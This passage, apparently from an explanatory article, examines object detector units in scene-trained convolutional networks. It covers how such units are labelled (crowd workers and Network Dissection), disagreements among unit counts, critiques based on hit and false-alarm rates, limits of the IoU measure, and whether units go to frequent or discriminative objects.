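# Which objects become detector units in scene-trained convolutional networks, and why

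## What is an object detector unit, and how is one found?

An object detector unit is a single channel in a convolutional neural network that responds strongly where one kind of object, such as a lamp, appears in an image, and weakly or not at all elsewhere. These networks learn to classify images from labelled examples. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) write in *Image Classification with CNNs* that convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, before transformers, a newer design, took over.

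Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT reported in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) that a network trained only to name scenes, such as bedroom, street or art gallery, contained object detector units, even though it was never given object labels such as "bed" or "lamp". The number of units for each object correlated 0.54 with how common the object was and 0.84 with how many scene categories it was the best cue for. One interpretation is that the training task shapes what a network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. To judge that interpretation, we first need to know what a unit is and what it takes to call one a lamp detector.

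### From a photograph to a scene label

The network receives a photograph of a bedroom as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue). A filter is a much smaller grid of numbers, called weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, plus a constant. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter to the next position and repeats the calculation. In an example from the lecture slides of Li and colleagues, the image is 32 pixels on each side and the filter is 5 pixels on each side. With three colours, the filter needs 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 multiplications at each position, and it fits into the image at 28 × 28 positions. The output is therefore a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called the filter's activation map for that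 image, which shows roughly where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

A convolutional layer holds many filters and produces one activation map for each. "Unit" here means one such channel, that is, one learned filter applied at every position. A unit thus has a single set of weights but many responses to any one image, so one can ask both how strongly it responds and where. (Some authors count each position separately. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, credit their network with 650,000 neurons on that way of counting, although its convolutional layers have only 1,376 units in the sense used here.)

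That network is AlexNet, and both networks in the 2014 comparison share its design. It has five convolutional layers. After each convolution, the network replaces negative responses with zero and passes the resulting maps to the next layer. Each filter in the second layer covers all the maps from the first, so a unit there can respond to a combination of features, such as an edge next to a patch of colour. Units in the third layer respond to combinations of those combinations, and this continues through the later layers. Max-pooling follows the first, second and fifth convolutional layers. A small window slides over each map and passes on only the largest number inside it, which shrinks the map and discards some information about exact position.

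The layer sizes that Zhou and colleagues give are as follows.

| Layer | Units | Size of each activation map |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 |
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 |
| fc6 and fc7 | 4,096 each | a single number |

By conv5 the bedroom photograph has become 256 small maps, and most of the work on object detectors concerns these. The 2014 study labelled units at pool5 and later studies labelled them at conv5, but these are the same 256 units after and before pooling. The next two layers, fc6 and fc7, are fully connected, so every unit in them takes input from every number in the layer below, and the units are no longer arranged by position in the image. A final layer turns their output into a probability for each possible label, perhaps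 0.7 for "bedroom" and 0.2 for "hotel room", with the rest spread over the other categories.

Training, rather than an engineer, sets the filters. As Krizhevsky and colleagues explain, every weight starts as random noise. In each training step, the network processes some labelled images and the training program measures the error, which is large when the correct label received a low probability. Working backwards through the layers, the program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough steps, the first layer's filters show recognisable patterns. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* describes the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer, each 11 × 11 pixels, as detectors of oriented edges, frequencies and blobs of opposed colours.

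The training objective is the quantity that this procedure minimises, here the error in predicting scene labels. It includes no labels for objects such as beds, so if a unit comes to respond to beds, the corrections that produced it all came from errors in predicting scenes.

### The Places network and the ImageNet network

Zhou and colleagues compared two AlexNets, each trained from scratch on a single dataset. The ImageNet network, taken from earlier work, was trained on 1.3 million images in 1,000 object categories. Its top-1 accuracy was 57.4%, meaning that its most probable label was correct for that share of test images. The Places network was trained on 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories and reached 50.0%. These percentages cannot be used to rank the networks, since the tasks differ. Guessing would give about 0.5% on the scene task and 0.1% on the object task.

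The claim that the Places network had no object labels rests on how the scene labels were made. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, took their list of scene names from an earlier dataset, SUN, whose makers had searched the dictionary-like database WordNet for terms that could complete the phrase "I am in a place". They entered each name into image search engines, adding common adjectives such as "messy" or "sunny" for variety. Crowd workers then went through the downloaded pictures one scene category at a time, answering yes or no to questions such as "is this a cliff?" Each batch of 750 images contained 60 control images with known answers, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 90% of these right. Each picture in the resulting collection had one scene name, so a bedroom picture is labeled "bedroom" but has no label for the bed or its location in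 the picture.

The training data has no object labels, but it still uses human categories. The 205 scene names are English words, and people decided which pictures belonged under each one.

The ImageNet and Places networks differ much more in their later layers than in their early ones. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both networks, roughly half of them object pictures from ImageNet and half scene pictures from SUN, and selected the 100 images that produced the largest total response in each layer. At pool2, ImageNet pictures made up 55% of the top 100 in the ImageNet network and 47% in the Places network. At fc7, the figures were 78% and 24%. Any effect on the units that is specific to scene training should therefore show up late in the network.

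Relating units to objects also requires scene images in which people have marked the objects. *SUN Database* (Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues, 2014) describes a collection of 131,072 such images in 908 scene categories, with scene and object labels. The 2014 study of detector units used 8,220 fully annotated SUN images from the same 205 categories as its training set, none of which duplicates a Places image. The researchers used these annotations only to study the network after training.

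### Labelling units with crowd workers

The 2014 method starts with a similar mixed set of 200,000 pictures and finds the ones a unit responds to most. A whole picture is poor evidence of what a unit detects, because a picture of a bedroom may contain a bed, a lamp and a window. So the researchers had to work out which part of each picture caused the response.

In theory, a pool5 unit's response at one position can depend on a square of 195 × 195 pixels. Zhou and colleagues measured how much of that square affects the response in practice. They covered an 11 × 11 pixel patch of the picture with random values, recorded how much the unit's response changed, and repeated this at three-pixel steps, using about 5,000 altered copies of each picture. A part of the picture was important if covering it changed the response a great deal. Averaged over a unit's top pictures, the important area at pool5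 in the Places network was only about 72 pixels across. The researchers could use this estimate to crop each picture to the region the unit was responding to.

They then showed the 60 highest-scoring regions for each unit to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. A worker first wrote down what the 60 had in common, in free text ("car", "blue", "vertical lines"). The researchers offered no list of terms to choose from, because a list might have hidden themes that they had not thought of. The worker next marked the images that did not fit the theme, and finally assigned the theme to one of six levels:

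- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood or a square grid
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a head or a leg
- objects, such as a car or a person
- scenes, such as a kitchen or a corridor

To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit. Workers had to mark these as misfits before they could submit the task.

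A unit's precision is the share of its images that fit the theme. If a worker writes "lamp" and marks 9 of the 60 images as misfits, precision is 51/60, or 85%. With 18 misfits, it is 70%. Zhou and colleagues included only units with a precision above 75% when they tallied what units respond to. About 60% of the units in each layer met this cutoff. By this test, an object detector unit is one that meets the cutoff and whose theme is an object. To compare the themes with the SUN annotations, the researchers translated the workers' free-text tags into SUN's category names by hand.

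This precision is based on only the top 60 of 200,000 pictures, or 0.03%. A unit could have perfect precision for lamps and still fail to respond to most lamps, or respond moderately to something quite different that never appears in the top 60.

### Network Dissection

Having people label each unit is also slow. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced this approach because, as they explain in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, it does not scale to networks much larger than AlexNet. The replacement, which first appeared the same year in a shorter paper, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), compares a unit's activation maps with regions that people have already outlined and named.

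The outlines come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues made by merging five existing ones. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Annotators marked individual pixels for most of these, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. One pixel can carry several labels, so a pixel on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

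1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Collect the responses from all positions in all images, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the annotations, interpolating between its points. (At conv5 there are only 13 × 13 of them.)
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This gives the unit's active region $M_k(x)$ in image $x$.
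5. For each concept $c$, compare the active region with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) over the whole dataset.

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels. The numerator counts pixels that are both active and labelled $c$, and the denominator counts pixels that are active, labelled $c$, or both. Because the source datasets did not all label the same things, the sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as $c$ (if $c$ is an object, at least one object label).

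Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dataset consists of three images and the concept is "lamp".

| Image | Active pixels | Lamp pixels | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 400 | 900 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Hotel room | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Kitchen | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 900 | 1,900 | 300 | 2,500 |

The IoU is 300/2,500, or 0.12. The missed lamp in the hotel room and the false alarm in the kitchen both lower the score. The missed lamp would not affect a precision score based on a unit's top 60 regions.

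Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, the unit takes the label with the highest score. This cutoff is stricter than it looks, because the activation threshold lets through only about 0.5% of positions, a tiny area next to a large object. If an object covers 5% of all the pixels in the dataset, a unit that responds only inside the object can score at most about 0.1, while an active region of the same size scattered at random would score below 0.005. For an object that covers much less of the dataset, the maximum score is higher and 0.04 is easier to reach. The cutoff is therefore partly a convention. Bau and colleagues report that moving it changes how many units count as detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

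They also point out that a unit responding to something recognisable will score badly if Broden has no label for it. Crowd workers could have named it, since they answered in free text.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a later version of the test, which set the threshold at the top 1% of responses and kept the IoU cutoff at 4%. It replaced hand-drawn outlines with a separate computer vision model that marks out 1,825 concepts in any image. The researchers applied the test to VGG-16, a deeper network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on 365 Places categories. The training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but never "airplane", and pictures in those categories do not always contain one. Even so, unit 150 in the last convolutional layer matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. On ImageNet pictures, which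 the network had not seen in training, the researchers checked only whether the unit's peak response exceeded a fixed value. This separated the two airplane categories from all the other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The automatic labels do not always agree with human ones. Bau and colleagues found that raters confirmed a human-written description for 194 of the 256 conv5 units in the Places AlexNet. In a second round, raters accepted the human descriptions of these units 91% of the time and the Network Dissection labels 71% of the time. At conv1 the figures were 82% and 37%. Some of the disagreements are about what kind of thing a unit responds to. For example, human annotators described one conv4 unit as a window detector, while Network Dissection matched it to a chequered texture.

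## Which objects were found to have units, and can the list be trusted?

At pool5, the last convolutional stage of the Places network, Zhou and colleagues found 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. They report that 115 of the 256 units there do not detect objects, which leaves 141 that do. The allocation is uneven, since buildings, people and lamps take 30 of the 141, about a fifth. Lamps are a clearer example than buildings of detectors learned without a label for the object. None of the 205 scene names in the training labels is a kind of lamp, but some, such as "skyscraper", are names for buildings, so the network did get something close to a building label.

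Both of the 2014 correlations (0.54 with object frequency, 0.84 with the most-informative count) use the number of units per object as a variable. If the labelling method favours some kinds of object over others, that bias also affects the correlations.

### Three totals for one network

Two sets of slides give 151 object units in the Places network, ten more than the 141 the paper implies. One is Zhou's *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, from a later talk. The other is a presentation of the 2014 paper, which Hays reproduces in *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a computer vision lecture. That presentation also gives the correlation with object frequency as 0.53 rather than 0.54. The researchers may have revised some unit labels between the slides and the paper, but they do not explain the difference.

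A third count comes from the 2017 work on Network Dissection, in which Zhou and colleagues had raters check human-written descriptions of the same 256 units. Of the 194 descriptions the raters confirmed, 114 were of objects, 23 of textures, 21 of scenes, 16 of object parts, 12 of colours and 8 of materials.

Part of the gap between 114 and 141 probably comes from doubtful units. If about 60% of the pool5 units met the 75% precision cutoff, about 154 passed. If those included all 141 object units, only about 13 would remain for every texture, scene, part, colour and material in the layer, which is hard to reconcile with the 80 non-object descriptions that raters later confirmed. The inventory therefore seems to include units that fail the paper's own cutoff. One example from Zhou's slides is unit 112, "pool table", which has the type "object" and a precision of 70%.

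The line between objects and other types is unclear too. Workers labelled "pool table" an object, but the slides in Hays's lecture also show unit 22, "dinner table", labelled a scene with a precision of 60%. Someone looking at crops of laid tables could reasonably choose either type, and the choice decides whether the unit counts towards the total.

By any of these counts, between 45% and 59% of the layer's units respond to objects, so the main finding holds whichever count is right. The counts for individual objects are less reliable, because relabelling one unit changes the lamp count by a sixth, and an object with one unit could easily have had none.

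### Counts in other networks

The ImageNet network has fewer object units than the Places network, although it was trained with object labels. According to Zhou's slides, 59 of the ImageNet network's 256 units are object units, and 15 of its units respond to dogs. The 2014 paper reports that the ImageNet network has more units for object parts, which makes sense if parts help distinguish one object from another.

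Bau and colleagues counted kinds of object, rather than units, in a VGG-16 network trained on 365 scene categories. The 512 units of the network's last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 kinds of part, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units can match the same class, as happened with airplanes, so this layer must have more than 51 object detector units. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 object classes but 25 kinds of part.

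| Network | Basis of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Places AlexNet, pool5 | Workers' labels, 2014 paper | 141 of 256 units |
| Places AlexNet, pool5 | Workers' labels, Zhou's slides | 151 of 256 units |
| Places AlexNet, conv5 | Human descriptions that raters confirmed | 114 of 256 units |
| ImageNet AlexNet, pool5 | Workers' labels, Zhou's slides | 59 of 256 units |
| VGG-16 on Places365, last convolutional layer | IoU of at least 0.04 | 51 object classes among 512 units |

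A list from a single trained network might also depend on its random starting weights. In the 2017 work, Zhou and colleagues trained the Places AlexNet three more times from different starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors and of distinct concepts detected each time. These similar totals do not establish that the same objects received units in each run. Other changes affected the number of detectors more. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the responses within each layer during training, reduced the number substantially but left accuracy almost unchanged (50.5% against 50.0%). Tripling the number of units at conv5 to 768 produced detectors for many more distinct concepts at about the same accuracy, but a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. So the task and the images alone do not determine the number of detectors.

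The 15 building units probably don't mean that the network detects buildings especially well. In ResNet-152, a much deeper network, the number of detectors for an object class was almost unrelated to how closely each one matched the object. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of detectors for each class and their average IoU, so a straight line through the points would explain less than 1% of the variation.

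### Misses and false alarms

A name such as "lamp" on the list suggests that the unit responds to lamps in general. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) challenged this most directly in *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, where they tested units as one would test a diagnostic instrument. They ran the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the responses of 233 conv5 units and nearly 5,000 units in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7.

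They then compared several ways of measuring how selective a unit is. One follows the 2014 method and takes the 60 images that activate the unit most, then finds the largest share that belongs to a single ImageNet category. Another compares the unit's average response to its favourite category, $\mu_A$, with its average response to everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}$$

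Gale and colleagues found that both measures gave misleadingly high estimates. Averaging can cause this. Suppose a unit responds at 100 to one lamp in ten, at zero to the other nine, and at 1 to everything else. Its average response is 10 for lamps and 1 for everything else, so it scores (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.82, although it doesn't respond to 90% of lamps.

Gale and colleagues recommend measures from signal detection theory. For a given threshold, the hit rate is the share of images from the category that exceed it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that responds equally often to both groups. For each unit, Gale and colleagues searched all the categories and thresholds and kept the combination with the highest informedness. Even at these most favourable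 settings, the most selective units had a poor hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. None was nearly as selective as units that some of the same researchers had found in recurrent networks trained on short-term memory tasks. Those units responded more strongly to every instance of one letter or word than to anything else.

Gale and colleagues also examined a few units that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors in the convolutional networks VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, with some versions trained on objects and others on scenes. They again found poor results and concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

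That conclusion is broader than the evidence. Most of the units came from the ImageNet AlexNet, and the small selection of scene-trained units came from other designs, so the building and lamp units of the 2014 inventory remain untested by these measures. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one category, so if a photograph in the "parking meter" category has a bus in the background, a response to the bus counts as a false alarm. This could inflate false-alarm rates, but it cannot explain why a unit misses many images in its own category.

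ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds, so a good unit for dogs in general could look like a bad unit for terriers. This is a fair objection to measuring the share of the top 60 images that fall in one category, since the 60 would be spread over many breeds, but it is a weak objection to using informedness. Suppose a tenth of all photographs show dogs and a unit responds to every dog and nothing else. For a single breed, its hit rate is 100% and its false-alarm rate is just under 10%, so its informedness is still about 0.9.

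### How much do false alarms matter when an object is rare?

A defender of the list can reply that even an excellent detector of something rare will usually be wrong when it responds. For example, 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs are of monarch butterflies. A unit that responded to 90% of those and only 5% of the rest would respond to about 1,100 photographs of monarchs and 36,000 of other things, so about 97% of its responses would be wrong.

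| | Monarch | Not Monarch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,241 | 720,295 | 721,536 |
| Photographs that activate the unit | 1,117 | 36,015 | 37,132 |

Only 1,117 of the 37,132 photographs that activate the unit, about 3%, show a Monarch. Its informedness is still 0.85, because it activates on 90% of the Monarch photographs and 5% of the others. Most of the photographs that activate it show something else because there are 580 other photographs for each Monarch.

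The airplane unit in VGG-16 shows the same effect. Its balanced accuracy on ImageNet is 85.6%, which is the average of two rates: the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it. Suppose both rates are 85.6%. Airplanes account for two of the 1,000 categories, so if the categories are equally large, about 99% of the images above the threshold show something other than an airplane.

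Such a unit can still be useful to the layers above it. In the Monarch example, a response raises the probability that the photograph shows a Monarch from 0.17% to 3%, a factor of more than 17. The later layers combine this with evidence from hundreds of other units, so classification doesn't require each unit to separate an object completely from everything else.

But the reply answers only the complaint that most of the images that activate a unit show something else. Gale and colleagues mainly report hit rates, which are calculated only from images that contain the object, and false-alarm rates, which are calculated only from images that don't. An object's rarity therefore doesn't lower the hit rate or raise the false-alarm rate.

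The reply is also weaker for more common objects, and the objects with the most units in the Places network are common. If 30% of scene photographs contained a building, a unit with the same hit and false-alarm rates would be right about 89% of the time when it responded, so the scarcity of buildings could not explain a building unit that was usually wrong.

The reply doesn't justify the 2014 precision score either. A unit whose top 60 images all showed Monarchs would have 100% precision, even though those 60 are less than 5% of the Monarchs in the collection.

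### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Even a unit that responds reliably may have the wrong name. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) studied how well different scores distinguish a correct description of a unit from one that is too general or too specific. In their introductory example, a unit is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It responds only to the dogs and the cat, so the right description is "pet".

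| Description | Share of active images that fit it | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 2014 study called the first score precision, but Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will respond. This score gives full marks to both "pet" and "animal", so it cannot penalise a description for being too general. The second score cannot penalise one for being too specific, and gives full marks to "dog" and "cat". Only IoU, which compares the images in both directions, identifies "pet" as the right answer.

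Oikarinen and colleagues tested this more widely, on 18 scores. They altered the labels for the correct concept and checked whether each score fell. In one test they randomly removed half of the positive labels, making the concept too narrow, and in the other they added labels, making it too broad. Only five scores passed both tests: IoU, the F1 score (a close relative of IoU), the Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Judging a unit only by the images that activate it most failed at least one of the tests.

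The high counts for buildings, which have 15 units, and people may partly reflect the breadth of those words, since a broad everyday name can cover units that respond to different things. For example, one unit might respond only to rows of windows and another only to church towers, yet every crop in both units' top images could show part of a building. If the workers wrote "building" for both, both would receive a high precision, and the inventory would record two units for one object. A worker could have written "tower" for the second unit, but the scoring does not favour the narrower word. Translating the tags into SUN's category names could remove further distinctions.

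The 2014 study included a check that accounts for misses. Zhou and colleagues used the pool5 units to mark out objects in the annotated SUN images and calculated an average precision for each discovered class. Average precision summarises precision and hit rate across all thresholds and is essentially the area under the precision-recall curve, one of the five scores that pass both tests. They describe the performance of many units as very high. This supports the labels of those units better than agreement on the top 60 images does, but the description does not cover the whole list.

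When an object is rare, the measures that Gale and colleagues prefer can also fail to show that a unit's name is too narrow. The unit described earlier responds to 90% of Monarchs and 5% of other photographs. If a random half of the Monarchs lost their label, its hit rate on the remaining 620 would still be about 90%. The unlabelled Monarchs it responds to would now count as false alarms, but they would add only about 560 to the existing 36,000, raising the false-alarm rate from 5.00% to 5.07%. Informedness would stay at about 0.85, while the IoU (counted over whole photographs) would fall by half, from 0.030 to 0.015.

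Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUC, the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate, fails their tests. The Monarch calculation shows why a score built from these two rates can fail, and the same weakness applies to the airplane unit's result. Its balanced accuracy of 85.6% is good evidence that the unit responds more to airplanes than to most things, but the score would barely change if the unit also responded to every kite and seagull, as long as these were rare in the test images.

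IoU does not have this weakness, but it gives low scores to units that detect rare objects. The imaginary Monarch unit, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, scores 0.03. If the 0.04 cutoff applied to whole photographs, the unit would not count as a detector.

### Size limits built into IoU

Network Dissection applies its cutoff to pixels, and the low ceiling that this puts on the scores for large objects is one case of a general limit. Let $q$ be the share of all pixels on which the unit is active and $p$ the share that the object covers. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the combined area cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

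$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}$$

A unit reaches this limit only if its active region lies entirely inside the object or covers it completely. The activation threshold sets $q$ at about 0.005 for every unit. Even an ideal unit needs an IoU of at least 0.04 to qualify. A small object must therefore satisfy $p/0.005 \ge 0.04$, so it must cover at least 0.02% of the pixels. A large object must satisfy $0.005/p \ge 0.04$, so it can cover at most 12.5%.

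Within the range, the cutoff is much more demanding for some objects than for others. If a share $h$ of the unit's active area lies on the object, the overlap is $hq$ and the combined area is $p + q - hq$. Setting the ratio equal to 0.04 and solving for $h$ gives the smallest share that passes:

$$h = \frac{0.04\,(p+q)}{1.04\,q}$$

| Share of pixels the object covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active area that must lie on the object |
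|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | cannot qualify |
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% (and it must cover the whole object) |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot qualify |

The label "detector" covers quite different degrees of selectivity, depending on the size of the object. If an object covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit can qualify with 92% of its active area elsewhere. The remaining 8% is far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, but less than most people would expect of a detector. If the object covers 10% of the pixels, about four-fifths of the unit's active area must fall on it.

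An object's share of the pixels is its frequency multiplied by its typical size, so the test selects for both. If walls appear in 60% of the images and fill 30% of each of those, they cover 18% of all pixels, and a perfect wall unit would fail. If lamps appear in 10% of the images and fill 1% of each, they cover 0.1% and can qualify easily. An object can also cover too few pixels. In a set of 30,000 images, an object that fills 5% of each image in which it appears must appear in about 120 images to reach the minimum of 0.02%. Broden includes any label with at least 10 samples, so an object can be in the vocabulary and still have no realistic chance of matching a unit.

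These limits are less rigid than they look, because an object's IoU is computed only on Broden images with at least one object label. The activation threshold fixes the unit's active share over the whole dataset, but its share within this subset can be higher or lower. If half of the images had object labels and the unit was active only in those, $q$ within the subset would be 1%, and an object could cover up to 25% of the subset and still qualify. If the unit was mostly active on texture images, $q$ within the subset would be below 0.5%, which would allow smaller objects to qualify and exclude more of the large ones. The inequality still holds with shares measured on the subset, but the permitted range depends on where each unit is active.

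With $q$ set at 1%, as in the VGG-16 count, the permitted range is 0.04% to 25%. Some of the difference between the VGG-16 list and a list made with the earlier settings could therefore come from the test rather than the network.

The ceiling did not affect the 2014 correlations, which used human labels, but the human test also favors common objects. To exceed 75% precision, at least 46 of a unit's 60 top images must fit the label, so an object visible in fewer than 46 of the 200,000 pictures cannot qualify. A unit that responds to upright edges in daylight will have many buildings among its top images because outdoor photographs contain many buildings, and a worker may name buildings as the common theme. This would create some correlation between an object's frequency and its number of units even if the network had no tendency to represent common objects.

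### Things without a name

Both labelling methods can find only what people can name. Every label in Broden corresponds to an English word. Zhou and colleagues merged synonyms and excluded 29 that were too general, such as "machine" for a car. Broden includes 584 object classes, with an average of 491 samples each. A unit that responds consistently to something outside this vocabulary may also get the label of whatever overlaps with it most. The automatic method labelled one conv4 unit in the Places network "crosswalk", while human annotators labelled it "horizontal lines".

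Workers who answer in free text still have to recognise a theme and name it within a short paid task. The comparison with SUN then leaves out any tag that has no matching SUN category, because such a tag has no frequency or most-informative count to use in the two correlations.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the 115 units that did not detect objects may reflect incomplete learning, or may represent textures and parts that complement the objects. Some of these units may also respond reliably to a visual pattern that is useful for recognising scenes but has no ordinary name. In the 2017 work, raters did not confirm the descriptions of 62 of the 256 conv5 units. This could happen either because a unit had no consistent pattern or because its pattern was consistent but poorly described.

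## Do units go to the most frequent objects or to the most discriminative ones?

The Places network has 15 units that detect buildings but none for many other common objects. Zhou and colleagues considered whether the network might develop units for the objects that appear most often or for those that help to tell one scene category from another. The number of units per object has a correlation of 0.54 with object frequency and 0.84 with the most-informative count. This favours the second explanation, but the two are harder to separate than they appear from these correlations, because an object has to be fairly common before it can help with many pictures.

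### Computing the two correlations

The researchers already had a hint from a separate experiment on SUN pictures that the network classified correctly. Using outlines that people had drawn, they removed objects one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct category's score least, until the network got the category wrong. The remaining objects were roughly the minimum the network needed. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96% of cases. In bedrooms, the bed remained in 87%, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The network could usually recognise a bedroom without a wall, even though walls are the most frequent object in SUN.

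That experiment concerns whole pictures. To find out which objects have units, Zhou and colleagues did the following:

1. Count how often each object occurs in the 8,220 annotated SUN images.
2. Count the pool5 units that carry each object's label, after translating the crowd workers' tags into SUN's names.
3. Correlate the two counts. The result is 0.54.
4. Take one object at a time and measure how well the human annotations of that object alone classify the images into scenes.
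5. For each scene category, find the object that does best. An object's most-informative count is the number of categories it wins.
6. Correlate the most-informative counts with the unit counts. The result is 0.84.

Steps 4 and 5 depend only on people's annotations of the images and don't involve the network. The most-informative count therefore measures how useful an object could be to any scene classifier, not how much this network relies on it.

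Object frequency probably means the number of instances of an object, not the number of images containing it. The frequency chart's axis runs to 15,000, but there are only 8,220 images, so a dining room with eight chairs presumably adds eight to the chair count. Zhou and colleagues describe the counts as following Zipf's law, under which the second most frequent object occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. A few objects, such as walls and windows, therefore account for a large share of all the objects in the images.

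A correlation of 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in unit counts that such a line accounts for, which is 29% for object frequency and 71% for the most-informative count. Zhou and colleagues conclude from these correlations that the network identifies the most discriminative objects "to a large extent". They close with the stronger claim that only objects that are informative for the scene task will emerge as detectors.

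The paper omits details needed to check this. It doesn't describe the classifier used in step 4, give the number of objects in the correlations, or name the type of correlation coefficient. It also gives no confidence interval for either figure and doesn't report how strongly the two predictors correlate with each other.

### Frequency and information in a world of four scenes

Suppose that a picture is equally likely to show a bedroom, a kitchen, an office or a street. Naming the scene takes two yes-or-no questions, so someone who hasn't seen the picture has 2 bits of uncertainty. The information an object carries is the average amount by which this uncertainty falls when one learns whether the object is present:

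$$I = H(\text{scene}) - H(\text{scene} \mid \text{object present or absent})$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty in bits, which for scenes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$.

If beds appear in 90% of bedrooms and in no other scene, a bed is present in 22.5% of all pictures, and in those no uncertainty about the scene remains. In the other 77.5%, the probability of a bedroom falls to 3% and that of each other scene rises to 32%, which leaves 1.74 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.775 × 1.74, or 1.35 bits, so the bed carries 0.65 bits. The same calculation for three other objects gives the following.

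| Object | Where it appears | Share of pictures | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 90% of bedrooms, kitchens and offices, 10% of streets | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Bed | 90% of bedrooms | 0.225 | 0.65 |
| Clock | 20% of every scene | 0.20 | 0 |
| Stapler | 5% of offices | 0.0125 | 0.03 |

The wall appears three times as often as the bed but is less informative. The clock appears nearly as often as the bed but gives no information about the scene, because seeing one leaves the four scenes equally likely. If units went to frequent objects, the wall would have the most and the clock would have about as many as the bed. If they went to informative objects, the bed would have the most and the clock would have none.

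The two explanations are hard to separate because discriminativeness depends partly on frequency. A stapler, like a bed, identifies the scene with certainty whenever it appears, but it appears in only one picture in 80, so on average it provides very little information. If staplers appeared in 90% of offices, they would provide exactly as much information as beds, about 26 times what they provide now. We should therefore expect some correlation between frequency and discriminativeness even if the network responds only to discriminativeness.

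Whether frequency is an ingredient depends on the definition. George, Dixit and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Clustering for Robust Fine-Grained Scene Recognition*, describe a discriminative object as one that is common in one scene class and uncommon in the others. They worked with 18 kinds of shop, where books mostly indicate a bookstore but bottles appear in grocery, drug and household stores. Their formula ranks the scenes by their probability given that a detector has found object $o$, and takes the largest drop between neighbours in the ranking:

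$$\phi(o) = \max_r \left[\, p(c_r \mid o) - p(c_{r+1} \mid o) \,\right]$$

Here $c_r$ is the scene in position $r$. If detection is perfect, the bed and the stapler both score 1, because this measure ignores how often an object appears. The wall scores 0.29 and the clock scores 0. Zhou and colleagues could have drawn a clearer contrast with frequency by correlating unit counts with a measure of this kind.

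### Wins are not the same as bits

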